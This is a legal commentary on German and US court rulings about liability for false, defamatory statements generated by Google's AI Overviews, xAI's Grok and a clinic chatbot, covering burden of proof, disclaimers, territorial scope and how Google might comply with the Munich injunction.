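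A person who wants a statement of fact banned normally has to make it plausible that the statement is false. For seriously damaging claims, the burden is on the speaker instead, an exception the court derived from sections 186 and 187 of the German Criminal Code (Rn. 80). Under section 186, spreading a damaging claim about someone is an offence unless the claim is demonstrably true.

An opinion needs no justification and may be harsh or exaggerated. But when judges weigh it against the harm it does, they consider whether it was drawn from true facts or has no factual basis (Rn. 59).

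| Accusation against the publishers | Type | Who had to show what | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They run scams or use dubious practices, or are known for it | Opinion | Court weighed both sides | Rested mainly on the supposed ties to other firms | Ban for both |
| They have ties to certain other firms | Fact | Court did not say | Publishers' sworn declaration; nothing specific from Google | Ban for both |
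| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Court weighed both sides | Customer reviews described no such traps | Ban for both |
| They rely on phone calls that never took place, or send unexpected bills after such calls | Fact | Court did not say | An article about a different business; nothing from Google | Ban for the first publisher; the second did not ask |
| They demand payment from customers who have already paid | Fact | Google had to show truth | Unverified customer reviews | Ban for both |
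| They often change names and web addresses to avoid identification | Fact | Google had to show truth | Unverified customer reviews | Ban for both |
| They do not unlock paid digital content | Fact | Google had to show truth | Unverified customer reviews | Ban for both |
| Nobody can reach them by phone, and they ignore written enquiries | Fact | Google had to show truth | Unverified customer reviews | Ban for both |
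| They work with a particular debt collector | Fact | Publishers had to show falsity | None | No ban |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | At most a reader's own conclusion | Did not arise | Court found the statement in neither overview | No ban |

### Three of the accusations in detail

The claim about ties to other firms was the simplest case. It was a statement of fact, and the court treated it as untrue because Google offered nothing specific to rebut the publishers' sworn declaration (Rn. 61, 68). The court therefore did not have to decide who bore the burden of proof. The published order's text redacts the other firms' names, but the screenshots in LG München I still show them. One of those names also ends in "24", which may help explain the mix-up.

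The claim that the publishers were known for dubious business practices was harder to classify as fact or opinion. It has a factual core, since a company is "known for" something only if a fairly large number of people have heard of it (Rn. 57). But "dubious" is an evaluation, and the court treated the whole sentence as an opinion because free speech is so important. This gave Google stronger legal protection, but it still lost because the accusation affected the core of the publishers' business, selling books and magazines, and rested mainly on claims about ties that the court had found to be untrue.

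The Munich court had to deal with a March 2026 judgment in Google's favour, in which the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a critical assessment can be lawful even if the critic gives no checkable reasons. The Munich judges replied that the overview did give reasons, and that these were false (Rn. 64). Oddly, this means the bare sentence "Verlagshaus24 is dubious" might be harder to ban than the same sentence with a false explanation. The distinction makes some sense, since readers can dismiss unexplained criticism more easily. A search engine that left out its reasons would still not be safe, because the court also counts a complete lack of basis against an opinion.

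The court was arguably too generous to Google when it also classed the accusation about subscription traps as an opinion (Rn. 71). The banned wording includes the claim that customers took out paid subscriptions without knowing it, which witnesses could confirm or deny. The classification did not change the result, because even the negative reviews that Google submitted did not describe this.

The claim about the debt collector shows most clearly how much the burden matters. According to the first overview, customers who did not pay received letters from debt collection companies, one of which it named. The court read this as a claim that the publishers worked with that company. It held that working with a debt collector is not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google. The publishers therefore had to make it plausible that the claim was false (Rn. 89), but their sworn declaration did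 not mention it.

The court left open whether the publishers worked with the debt collector because it had no reliable evidence either way. It also had none on whether the publishers could be reached by phone. Google lost on the phone claim because it had the burden of proof there, while the publishers had that burden on the debt collector claim and lost. One more sentence in the declaration might have changed the result on the debt collector. The publishers could also object that the overview listed the debt collector among the features of a suspected scam, which makes the claim look much worse than it would in a neutral company profile.

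The refusal to ban the last statement in the table is difficult to defend. The court held that neither overview contained it and that readers could at most infer it (Rn. 91). A court cannot ban an opinion that readers form themselves, because speakers would then have to anticipate and reject every possible conclusion. But the screenshot of the first overview ends with a warning to be extremely careful with Verlagshaus24 because it was a known scam that sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts.

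The grammatical subject of the selling in that sentence is the scam, not the publisher. The judges may have had this in mind, but few readers would notice the difference. The mistake, if it is one, probably does the publishers little harm, because the ban on accusing them of scams and dubious practices covers most of the same accusations.

### Opinions that nobody holds

When weighing the opinions, the court accepted that Google, though a foreign company, could in principle rely on freedom of expression. But it gave this freedom less weight because the algorithm's opinions did not express any person's convictions (Rn. 63). Freedom of expression protects people's interest in saying what they think and taking part in public debate. The judges regarded AI-assisted search mainly as a business activity and only secondarily, if at all, as a contribution to debate.

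The point about convictions is stronger than the point about business. Newspapers are businesses too, and their opinions are still protected. But a newspaper's restaurant critic has eaten the food and formed a view, and a language model has done neither.

The court considered only Google's interest in speaking, not users' interest in receiving a warning, although the article of the German constitution that protects speech also protects people's freedom to inform themselves from generally accessible sources. A correct warning about a dishonest shop is useful to a customer whether or not anyone at Google believes it. The omission mattered little in Munich, because users gain nothing from a warning based on false facts.

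For the same reason, the court probably did not need its argument about machine-made opinions. A journalist who had based the same accusation on the same invented ties would very likely have lost too. The argument could decide a case in which the facts are true. If a human critic called a hotel "overpriced" and correctly reported its prices, the critic would almost certainly win against the hotel. Google might lose over an overview that did the same if a machine's opinion carries less legal weight, and users would then no longer get a fair summary.

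### Fines, costs and territory

If Google breaches the order, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It can also order custody for members of Google's management, either in place of a fine it cannot collect or as a penalty in its own right. Custody may last up to six months for each breach and two years in total. Any fine goes to the state, not to the publishers.

These maximums are standard wording in German orders of this kind, and actual fines can be far lower. LG München I's *Ordnungsgeld wegen Zuwiderhandlung gegen Unterlassungsurteil* (2025), apparently a decision by the same chamber, concerned a news article about the owners of a luxury villa. The publisher had accepted a ban on one passage in March 2025, but the article was still online when the court decided on the fine four months later. The court set the fine at €1,500, or three days' custody if it could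 not collect the money. It took into account that this was a first breach and warned that further breaches would lead to considerably heavier penalties. The Higher Regional Court ruled in the same matter four weeks later, but the published decision does not give the outcome.

Google can be fined only if the publishers apply for it and show that Google breached the order. Google must also have been at least negligent, although the ban itself did not require fault. In the villa case, fault was easy to establish because the publisher could have deleted the passage at any time. It will be harder to establish if Google has installed a reasonable filter and a banned statement still gets through.

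The winner of an injunction must also use it within a month, so that nobody can revive an old order after circumstances have changed. The news publisher tried to escape its fine by arguing that its opponent had missed this deadline. The court disagreed, because applying for a fine within the month was enough.

Google must pay 80% of the court costs and 80% of each publisher's legal costs. Each publisher pays 10% of the court costs and 10% of Google's legal costs. The judgment does not explain the calculation, but the publishers won on 15 of their 19 requests, or 79%.

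Google asked the court to limit any ban to Germany. The court refused, reasoning that the EU rules that gave it jurisdiction also require other member states to recognise its judgment (Rn. 84). Google could therefore be in breach if the banned statements appeared to a user in Vienna. The reasoning does not support a worldwide ban, since EU rules do not require American or Swiss courts to recognise the judgment. The court did not state this limit or discuss whether the statements would also be unlawful under Austrian law. The question may seldom arise in practice, because the publishers sell mainly to German-speaking readers and the disputed texts were in German.

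The order is not limited to a particular search query either. Google had argued that the publishers' requests were too vague because they did not specify the search terms. The court considered it enough to refer to the statements as shown in the screenshots (Rn. 22). Google therefore cannot comply just by fixing the search for "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche". German courts generally extend such bans to differently worded statements with the same substance, though how far this goes can be disputed.

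### Why the change of text was not enough

Google no longer showed the disputed texts, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because the algorithms were unpredictable and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it showed them again (Rn. 83). German courts usually presume this risk once someone has made an unlawful statement, and stopping voluntarily does not normally remove it.

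This rule fits AI Overviews better than it fits newspapers. It is strict for a newspaper that has deleted an article, because the article will not come back unless someone republishes it. Google's system writes a new text for each query, so Google has no fixed text to delete. Google cited this variation as evidence that the problem had gone away, but it also means the problem could return.

Even rare errors matter if enough people search. If a repair reduced the chance of a banned statement to one in 1,000 searches, the statement would still have about an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 searches. A few clean test searches are also weak evidence that a repair worked. If the statement appeared in 1% of searches, a tester who ran 100 searches would miss it more than a third of the time.

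Google also argued that the change of text had removed the urgency that an injunction requires (Rn. 17). The court did not address urgency separately in its reasons. The judges may have thought that urgency followed from the continuing risk, but Google could raise the omission on appeal.

### How Google could comply

The order specifies the result Google must achieve but not the method. The crudest method would be to show no overview when someone searches for the publishers or their shop. This would be easy to implement and fairly reliable, and users would still get the ordinary links. But it would miss queries that don't mention them by name. If someone asked which magazine publishers use subscription traps, for example, the overview could still name Verlagshaus24.

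Google would therefore also need to check the finished text before showing it. A filter that searched for the shop's name near the word "dubious" would block the later overviews, which included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with a dubious firm, and would miss accusations worded differently. A second language model could compare the meaning of each overview with the list of banned statements. It would sometimes be wrong, but Google could set it to block doubtful cases, since the list is short and concerns only two companies.

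The court suggested comparing overviews with their source pages (Rn. 39). This would help against invented ties but would not be enough to comply with the whole order. If a customer writes in a review that the publishers do not unlock paid content, an overview that repeats the claim matches its source but still breaches the ban.

Google could also stop the system from using the law firm's article in answers about Verlagshaus24. That would address a probable cause of the error without removing a lawful article from the search results. But it would not prevent the same mistake if another page contained a similar warning, or if the model had got the connection from another source.

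In September 2026, after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court of Aachen banned false statements about a doctor in AI Mode, Google's chat-like search feature. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the judges found that Google could easily have checked the text by submitting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This is an easy first step, but the court placed considerable trust in a system that had just made the mistake. If the model accepts objections too readily, dishonest companies could also use it to get accurate warnings removed. Google would need to have the model check objections against the sources and have a person review unclear cases.

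How much of this Google must do to avoid a fine is unsettled. A company that did nothing after the order would clearly be negligent. If Google filtered its output, tested it regularly and corrected any lapse within hours, it would have a good argument that a single failure was not its fault. The publishers could reply that Google could have avoided the risk completely by not showing overviews about them. A court might accept that reply for two companies, but the reply would be much less reasonable if thousands of companies obtained similar orders.

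### Google's response

Google told MediaPost and other outlets that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews present web content. It added that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate, but that some miss context or misinterpret web pages, as can happen with all its search features.

Google's description of the errors as narrow is reasonable if the ruling rests on the claims that no linked page contained. It doesn't fit the court's broader argument from wording and structure, which would cover practically every overview. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's argument in court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible. Google had an obvious interest in stressing the ruling's consequences before the judgment and playing them down afterwards.

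The comparison with other search features is weak because a list of links can include an irrelevant page, but it does not create a new accusation by wrongly combining that page with others.

Foo also reports that Google says it acts swiftly when overviews violate its policies. But three weeks after the publishers complained, Google was still asking for more information. Google may not have considered the text a violation, in which case its assurance would not help people in the publishers' position.

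### The appeal

The appeal that Google announced in June 2026 would go to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, which can reconsider both the facts and the law. Besides contesting whose statement the overview was, Google could challenge the lower weight the ruling gave to machine-made opinions, its failure to discuss urgency and its refusal to limit the ban to Germany. The publishers could ask for a ban on the two statements on which they lost, and file a declaration that covers the debt collector.

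No decision by the Higher Regional Court in this case was publicly known as of 5 December 2026. News reports and legal commentary also did not mention any main proceedings (a full trial with ordinary proof). The reports from June record that Google planned to appeal, not that it filed one. Bavaria's official database names the appeal court at the top of a decision once that court has ruled, as it does for the fine in the villa case. At the end of August, its entry for the Google judgment named no appeal court. Pfitzer discussed the Munich ruling in mid-October and mentioned no appeal decision. An unpublished decision or a settlement remains possible.

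Digital Policy Alert still listed the injunction as in force in late July. If a higher court found the injunction unjustified from the start, the publishers would have to compensate Google for losses caused by enforcing it. Those losses would probably be small, since Google has little to gain from showing these statements.

German law allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in injunction proceedings, so the Higher Regional Court's judgment on the injunction would normally be final. That judgment would not bind courts in Berlin or Hamburg. The Federal Court of Justice could rule on the dispute only if the dispute went to main proceedings. The publishers can start these, or Google can ask the court to set them a deadline for doing so. If Google instead accepts the injunction as a final settlement, there may never be a full trial about Verlagshaus24, and the Federal Court of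 Justice could rule on the issue only in another case.

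## How other German courts have ruled on AI-generated statements

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court also examined AI Overviews and found that users do not take the texts for Google's own content. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm had already ruled on other AI-generated statements, in different circumstances and partly under different laws.

### The perfume case in Berlin

The applicant before LG Berlin II belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group that sells its brands through selected dealers. It objected to how AI Overviews and AI Mode answered requests for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins), perfumes that imitate well-known ones. When a user asked for scent twins of a particular brand, Google's text listed several suppliers and linked to their websites (Rn. 9). For some searches, adverts for the originals and the imitations appeared directly above the overview. The company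 applied for an injunction under trademark and competition law, and the court rejected both claims.

A trademark owner can only stop others from "using" the mark, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets that word narrowly. A company uses a mark if it controls the use and if the mark is part of its own commercial communication, meaning the way it promotes its business (Rn. 37, 38). For example, an online marketplace may be using a shoe brand if customers could think it sells the shoes itself. But the Court of Justice decided in 2010 that Google does not use a mark when it lets advertisers book a brand name as a search term, even though they pay for it (Rn. 39).

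The Berlin court found that Google did not present the texts as its own content, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them (Rn. 41). In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user recognises that Google has merely created a new format for search results, in which AI summarises what the search has found, and does not expect Google to create its own content. The court inferred this from the many links, the previews and the overview's position above the ordinary results. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text, and the court would have taken the same view if the AI had not expressly referred to its sources (Rn. 42).

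The court also found that Google did not steer the content (Rn. 43). In its view, the answer depended only on which published information matched the query, and nothing suggested that Google favoured its advertisers' websites.

The competition claim failed because a perfume company and a search engine do not compete with each other (Rn. 53). Google received no payment for naming the suppliers and took no share of their sales, so any boost to those sales was only a side effect (Rn. 55).

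The applicant had stated three times in writing that it was not accusing Google of failing to act once it knew of an infringement (Rn. 33). The court therefore did not decide what Google must do after a complaint, and Google could not cite the judgment as permission to leave a reported unlawful overview online.

### Where Berlin and Munich disagree

The results differ largely because the cases involve different areas of law. A magazine that recommends a cheap perfume as a substitute for a famous one is making its own statement, but it isn't selling perfume. In the same way, Google could be the author of an overview without using the brand in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court reasoned similarly when it found it far-fetched that users would connect Google's search function with the products in its results (Rn. 46). That was probably enough to reject the trademark claim, whoever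 had made the statement. In a dispute about reputation, it doesn't matter whether the speaker was promoting anything.

The Berlin case also differed on its facts, because the AI texts summarised websites that actually compared the branded perfumes with imitations (Rn. 36). The judgment records no complaint that the AI had invented anything, whereas LG München I based its decision mainly on AI-generated statements that appeared on none of the linked pages.

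The Berlin court held that it could ban conduct only in Germany, under a special rule in the EU's trademark regulation. The Munich court refused to limit its order in this way, but the trademark rule does not govern disputes about reputation, so even on territory the two courts disagree less than it seems.

The Berlin and Munich courts disagreed about how users understand overviews. Both asked what a reasonable user would think and whether Google had visibly taken responsibility for the content. For the Berlin court, the links helped show that the content came from others. The Munich court rejected that argument because the text went beyond the linked pages and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Neither court cited research on how people read overviews.

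Both courts may have been right about the texts before them. Someone who asks for suppliers of imitation perfumes and gets a list of names with links will probably read it as a search result, while someone who searches for a shop and gets "Yes", followed by an accusation of fraud, is more likely to read it as a judgment about the shop. However, the Berlin court described how users see Google's AI functions in general and did not say that its finding depended on the type of question.

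The courts also treated disclaimers differently, but adding an ordinary reminder that AI makes mistakes would be unlikely to change the result in either court. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, Google doesn't need a disclaimer because users already know that the content comes from other people. The Munich court would probably find such a reminder insufficient.

The Munich court held that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that Google does not determine what a particular answer says. These findings are partly compatible, because Google can influence the algorithms without determining the new text they write for each query.

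The Berlin court's conclusion is still hard to defend. The court itself said that trademark law requires control because an order makes sense only against someone who can stop the use (Rn. 37). Google could use a simple filter to stop most overviews from naming a particular perfume. The court's reasoning would also have applied to autocomplete, where the suggestions depended on what other users had typed, yet in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice treated those suggestions as Google's own content. The Berlin judgment mentions neither that decision nor the Munich ruling.

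It is unclear how the Berlin judges would have decided the Verlagshaus24 case. They attributed the content of overviews to the websites behind them, but no website had claimed that the publishers had ties to dubious firms.

### Frankfurt: an overview about surgery

On 10 September 2025, eight months before the Munich ruling, the Regional Court of Frankfurt decided a case about an AI Overview (2-06 O 271/25). PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes extensively from the decision. Plastic surgeons objected to an overview for the search "penis enlargement". According to the overview, the operation involves cutting off the hidden inner part of the penis and moving it outwards, but surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold the penis in place. The applicants feared that the description would deter patients.

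The overview described an operation and apparently did not name the applicants, so a claim for damage to their reputation would have been difficult. The applicants relied mainly on section 19 of Germany's competition act, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their market position. The court accepted that Google is dominant in search and that overviews probably reduce visits to other websites. It also thought it "entirely possible" that a false overview could unfairly obstruct another company's business.

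This could help companies that an overview harms without naming them. For example, a false statement that a type of heat pump regularly catches fire could hurt every manufacturer of that type. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* stresses in its headline that false search information can justify an injunction, but the surgeons did not get one. The court found that the overview was not false when read as a whole, because the bullet points that followed explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments.

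The Frankfurt decision is consistent with the Munich court's refusal to let Google rely on the linked pages. In Frankfurt, the overview itself contained the clarification, so anyone who kept reading would find it. The Munich overviews contained no correction, and the linked pages would not have supplied one either.

The surgeons also argued that Google was favouring its own service, which the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from doing. The court rejected this because it regarded overviews as search results, not a separate product. The Berlin court took a similar view, but the Frankfurt judges did not conclude that Google could disclaim the content. According to PPC Land, they called an overview a "conglomerate" that Google generates from other people's information using its own techniques, and they doubted Google's claim that it had no influence on the output. Their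 decision shows that Google can be responsible for an overview even if it is a search result.

Google pointed to the heading "Overview with AI", a small blue asterisk and a menu with further information. PPC Land reports that the menu identified the content as AI-generated and that the court did not expressly decide whether these notices were sufficient. Its report does not mention a warning about errors in the menu. Google may have used different wording by the time of the Munich searches.

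### Hamburg: a chatbot's post about a campaign group

The Hamburg case is legally the closest to the Munich case because it also concerned an organisation's reputation. LG Hamburg (2025) issued an injunction on 23 September 2025 (324 O 461/25) against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok replies publicly to users from its own account on the social network X. On 6 August 2025, it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. According to the post, Campact, a political campaign group, received a high share of its money from the federal government.

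Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in that context, xAI had to show that it was plausibly true. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on this point (Rn. 4).

The court dealt with the role of AI in three short paragraphs (Rn. 5 to 7). It saw no reason to doubt that users would take Grok's posts as statements of fact even though a machine had written them. Users would give the posts particular weight because the chatbot described its statements as based on facts. As the operator of the account, xAI was responsible for the posts and had "at any rate" adopted them by presenting them there.

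The order does not mention a disclaimer. The post named its supposed sources, a television news programme and parliamentary reports, but the court did not discuss whether this made the claim theirs rather than xAI's. Naming them could hardly have helped xAI much, since the reference was too vague for a reader to identify a particular report.

The decision only weakly supports the Munich ruling because the court decided without an oral hearing and xAI did not defend the claim's truth. The statement was also easier to attribute to xAI than the overview was to Google. Grok's post stayed online under the account's name like any user's post, whereas an overview appears in a search engine, which people associate with other people's websites.

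According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must ensure that its AI no longer makes the false claim about Campact. The text of the order refers specifically to the post of 6 August, but deleting only that post would be risky because the ban probably also covers the same claim in other words.

### Hamm: a clinic's chatbot

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm went furthest in rejecting the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. Its judgment of 12 May 2026 (4 UKl 3/25), published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, concerned a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick". In April 2025, someone asked the company's website chatbot whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training,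 and in two further answers the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

After a consumer association complained, the company switched off the chatbot and had it reprogrammed. The company admitted the error but refused to sign an undertaking, so the association sued under the law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading claims about a business's qualifications. The court granted all the association's requests.

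The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers did not come from any human decision. It also said that the developer had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the doctors. The court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It compared the chatbot to software that assembled contracts from users' answers, which was the subject of an earlier Federal Court of Justice case. The provider had decided to offer that software, even though nobody there decided on the individual contracts.

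The court also held the company's fix against it. The company had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist) and had added a filter to suppress the word in its replies. For the court, this proved that the company could control what the chatbot told customers. The company could have taken the same steps before launch, since prospective patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications.

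That last point does not apply easily to Google. A clinic can predict the most important questions about its own staff, but Google cannot predict every false accusation about every company. The Hamm court also applied different rules. It rejected the company's reliance on the autocomplete judgment because the interferer liability discussed there no longer applies in this part of competition law. It added that the company would have lost under interferer liability too.

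The company also argued that the false answers could not influence customers, because people know chatbots make mistakes and that they need to check the answers. The court replied that general experience does not show this. In its view, many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they regard machines as less prone to error than people. It added that the company would hardly have used a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The Munich court made a similar argument about usefulness, but was willing to assume that users know they should check.

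The flat denial that users know about AI errors is hard to reconcile with the survey by Kelley and colleagues. But the court's conclusion does not depend on that denial, because a customer can know that AI makes errors and still believe a confidently worded answer about a doctor's qualifications.

The company was better placed than Google in one respect, because its website had correct profiles of both doctors. It argued that customers would look at them. The company still lost, though the court did not address the profiles separately. The judgment does not mention any warning next to the chatbot.

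The court left open whether an operator is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. Google could use this point, since a search for "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche" (scam) practically suggests the accusation. But the argument would be awkward because Google's own autocomplete had offered the word.

### Other rulings and an overview

The Regional Court of Kiel had already held an operator responsible for AI-generated statements in a case about false information that damaged a business. Oster and Busch quote the court's reasoning that the operator could not claim it had no part in an automatic process, because it had deliberately used AI to answer its users' queries. They also cite the Munich copyright judgment against OpenAI, which attributed the content of a model's outputs to the company. Because that case concerned copied works, the court did not have to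 decide who was making a statement.

In September 2026, the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop false statements about a doctor in AI Mode, although the Berlin court had described AI Mode and one other function as a new format for search results.

| Court and date | AI-generated text | Legal basis | Result | Warnings and users' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Overview about an operation | Abuse of market dominance | Application dismissed; text not false as a whole | AI label and menu; no express ruling on whether they were enough |
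| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok's post about Campact | Reputation | Injunction against xAI | No disclaimer discussed; users trust Grok's claim to be factual |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Chatbot's claims about a clinic's doctors | Unfair competition | Order against the clinic's operator; appeal admitted | Court denied that users generally know they must check |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Overviews about two publishers | Reputation | Injunction against Google on most statements | Ability to check the sources did not prevent liability |
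| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Overviews and AI Mode answers about perfumes | Trademark and unfair competition | Application rejected | No express distancing needed |

None of these courts ruled on a clear warning, displayed next to the text, that a particular claim might be false.

### Whether the rulings can be reconciled

Vetrugno sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as a convergence across different branches of German law. The four courts do agree that a company cannot disown a text merely because a machine wrote it. But Vetrugno leaves out the Berlin judgment, which is the main evidence against convergence. Two of the four decisions are also weaker evidence for it, because the Frankfurt court accepted only that liability was possible and the Hamburg court had very little argument from xAI to consider.

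Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to revisit the question on appeal from Hamm, but the Hamm court only gave permission for an appeal, and the company still had to file one. Even a Federal Court of Justice ruling in that case might settle little for Google. The court could confirm that a clinic is responsible for its chatbot's statements about its own doctors without deciding who is responsible for a search engine's summary of other people's websites.

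Grünecker thinks the Munich and Berlin courts differ markedly and prefers the Berlin approach. The firm considers it closer to the traditional distinction in European law between those who provide content and those who pass it on. It also argues that the approach better reflects how AI search works, since the system creates its summaries in response to users' queries and bases them on outside information. That description fits the perfume texts but not the supposed ties in Munich, because the traditional distinction presupposes that somebody else provided the content.

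*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), from another law firm, SKW Schwarz, argues that the two judgments do not necessarily contradict each other. On this reading, both courts asked whether the text still looked like a search result or had become an independent statement by the provider, which depends on its format, structure and content. The more evaluation a text contains and the further it moves from its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own.

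This explains the two results well, but it makes the Berlin court's reasoning sound narrower than it was. According to SKW Schwarz, the court stressed that a link backed each statement. But the published judgment mentions only numerous links, and the court said that users would understand the text the same way even without an express reference to the source.

Oster and Busch take almost the opposite view in an opinion from the same month as the Berlin judgment. They regard hallucinated answers as the operator's own content in every case, and they usually regard accurate summaries the same way. They argue that if an AI system condenses an academic article into bullet points, the result is no longer the author's text, and the author might not agree with it. The court decisions they list in support include Munich and Kiel but not Berlin.

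Their example shows convincingly that the author of the article should not have to answer for the summary. It is less clear that the operator is therefore asserting everything in it. A newspaper can report a minister's claim in its own words without making the claim itself, provided readers can tell whose claim it is. The Berlin court believed that the links and the search engine setting make this clear in AI Overviews, while Oster and Busch would require a much clearer sign, such as a marked quotation.

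The dispute therefore matters most for overviews that accurately repeat a false claim from another website. The Berlin court's reasoning would attribute such a claim to the website, while Oster and Busch would normally attribute it to Google. The Munich judgment contains arguments for both positions. The Berlin judgment does little to help Google if no website made the claim, as with the supposed ties to dubious firms.

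## How courts outside Germany have treated AI disclaimers

A company relying on a warning about AI errors will probably cite *Walters v. OpenAI* first. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. Google has since cited the case in Delaware litigation, so far without success.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated show and claims to be the "loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025). In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. According to the summary, the complaint accused Walters of defrauding and embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Lambert explains in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Walters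 was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had made such an accusation.

Riehl had good reasons to doubt the summary. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT "repeatedly warned" Riehl that its information was sometimes inaccurate. According to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, Riehl also knew that the chatbot could produce "fictional responses", received inconsistent answers and quickly worked out that the summary was false. Riehl later admitted never believing it.

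The court gave three grounds for its decision, and any one of them would have defeated the claim:

- **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports. The court relied on the warnings, the inconsistent answers and Riehl's own doubts.
- **No fault.** Walters was a public figure and could not prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. The court did not find OpenAI negligent either, because it had worked hard to reduce invented answers and had warned its users.
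- **No damages.** Walters conceded that the false summary had done no harm.

The court based each of the first two grounds only partly on the warnings, so its decision offers little guidance on cases where a reader sees one line of small print and has no other reason for doubt.

OpenAI also needed evidence to win. It had argued in a motion to dismiss that Riehl did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory, but the court denied that motion in January 2024, according to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). OpenAI won 16 months later on summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

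### Why the warnings counted in Georgia

A warning can help a defendant in two ways under American defamation law. It can change how a reasonable reader understands a statement. It can also be evidence that the company took care, which helps it against a claim of negligence even if the statement was false.

Only the first of these could have helped Google in Munich, because an order to stop does not require fault.

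The American fault rules are especially strict for public figures, who must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI met this standard because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The Georgia court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false, and Walters had none.

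In the United States, private individuals and ordinary companies usually have less to prove than public figures, since negligence can be enough. But Loeb & Loeb note that the Georgia court rejected strict liability, which requires no fault. American courts are also very reluctant to ban speech before a case is decided, so the quick order that the Munich publishers obtained would be hard to get there.

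### Exchanging the facts

If the Munich publishers had sued in Georgia, Google would have struggled to win on the first ground. The overviews apparently carried no warning, and nothing suggests that a typical customer knew not to trust them, as Riehl knew with ChatGPT. Google could have pointed to the links and the AI label, but the Georgia court had much more evidence than that.

Google would have done better on fault. The publishers are probably not public figures, so they might have needed to show only negligence. Google could have defended the two January overviews by describing its precautions, as OpenAI did. The February overview would have been harder to defend because the publishers had complained eight days earlier.

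The publishers would also have needed evidence of harm, or a rule that let the court presume it. They made no concession like Walters's, but they did not identify a lost customer in Munich because their German claim did not require one. Google might therefore have won the case even if it had lost the argument about what readers understood.

If Walters had asked the Munich court for an order against OpenAI, the court could easily have treated the summary as OpenAI's own statement, since no complaint contained the accusation. OpenAI's efforts to prevent hallucinations and the absence of damage, which were two of the three grounds on which it won the actual case, would not have mattered.

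The effect of the warnings would have been harder to decide. ChatGPT's repeated warnings hinted that its answers might be unreliable, which Google's overviews did not do, and the only reader, Riehl, was a sceptical journalist. But a general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes would not have told him that the claim about Walters was one of them. OpenAI would have had a respectable defence, though the Munich court's reasoning suggests that the court would have been sceptical.

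### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. These included claims that Starbuck had committed sexual assault, shot a man in the leg and taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented sources for the statements. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

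On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). It had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and ask only whether it was reasonably conceivable that the claim would succeed, so the opinion does not establish that Google defamed anyone. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer) discusses Delaware's unusually permissive rules for deciding motions to dismiss.

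Google argued, as OpenAI had done successfully, that no reasonable person would rely on the output after seeing its disclaimers, and that the disclaimers ruled out malice. Judge Adams left both arguments for later. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimer, and Google had not attached one as an exhibit. Google asked the court to accept the wording without further evidence, but Adams refused because it was unclear who had seen which notice. Adams wanted to know how prominent the notice was, what it said, and whether Google showed it to people asking about Starbuck.

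The Munich case also leaves most of these questions open. To show that a warning changed readers' understanding, Google must first show that they saw it.

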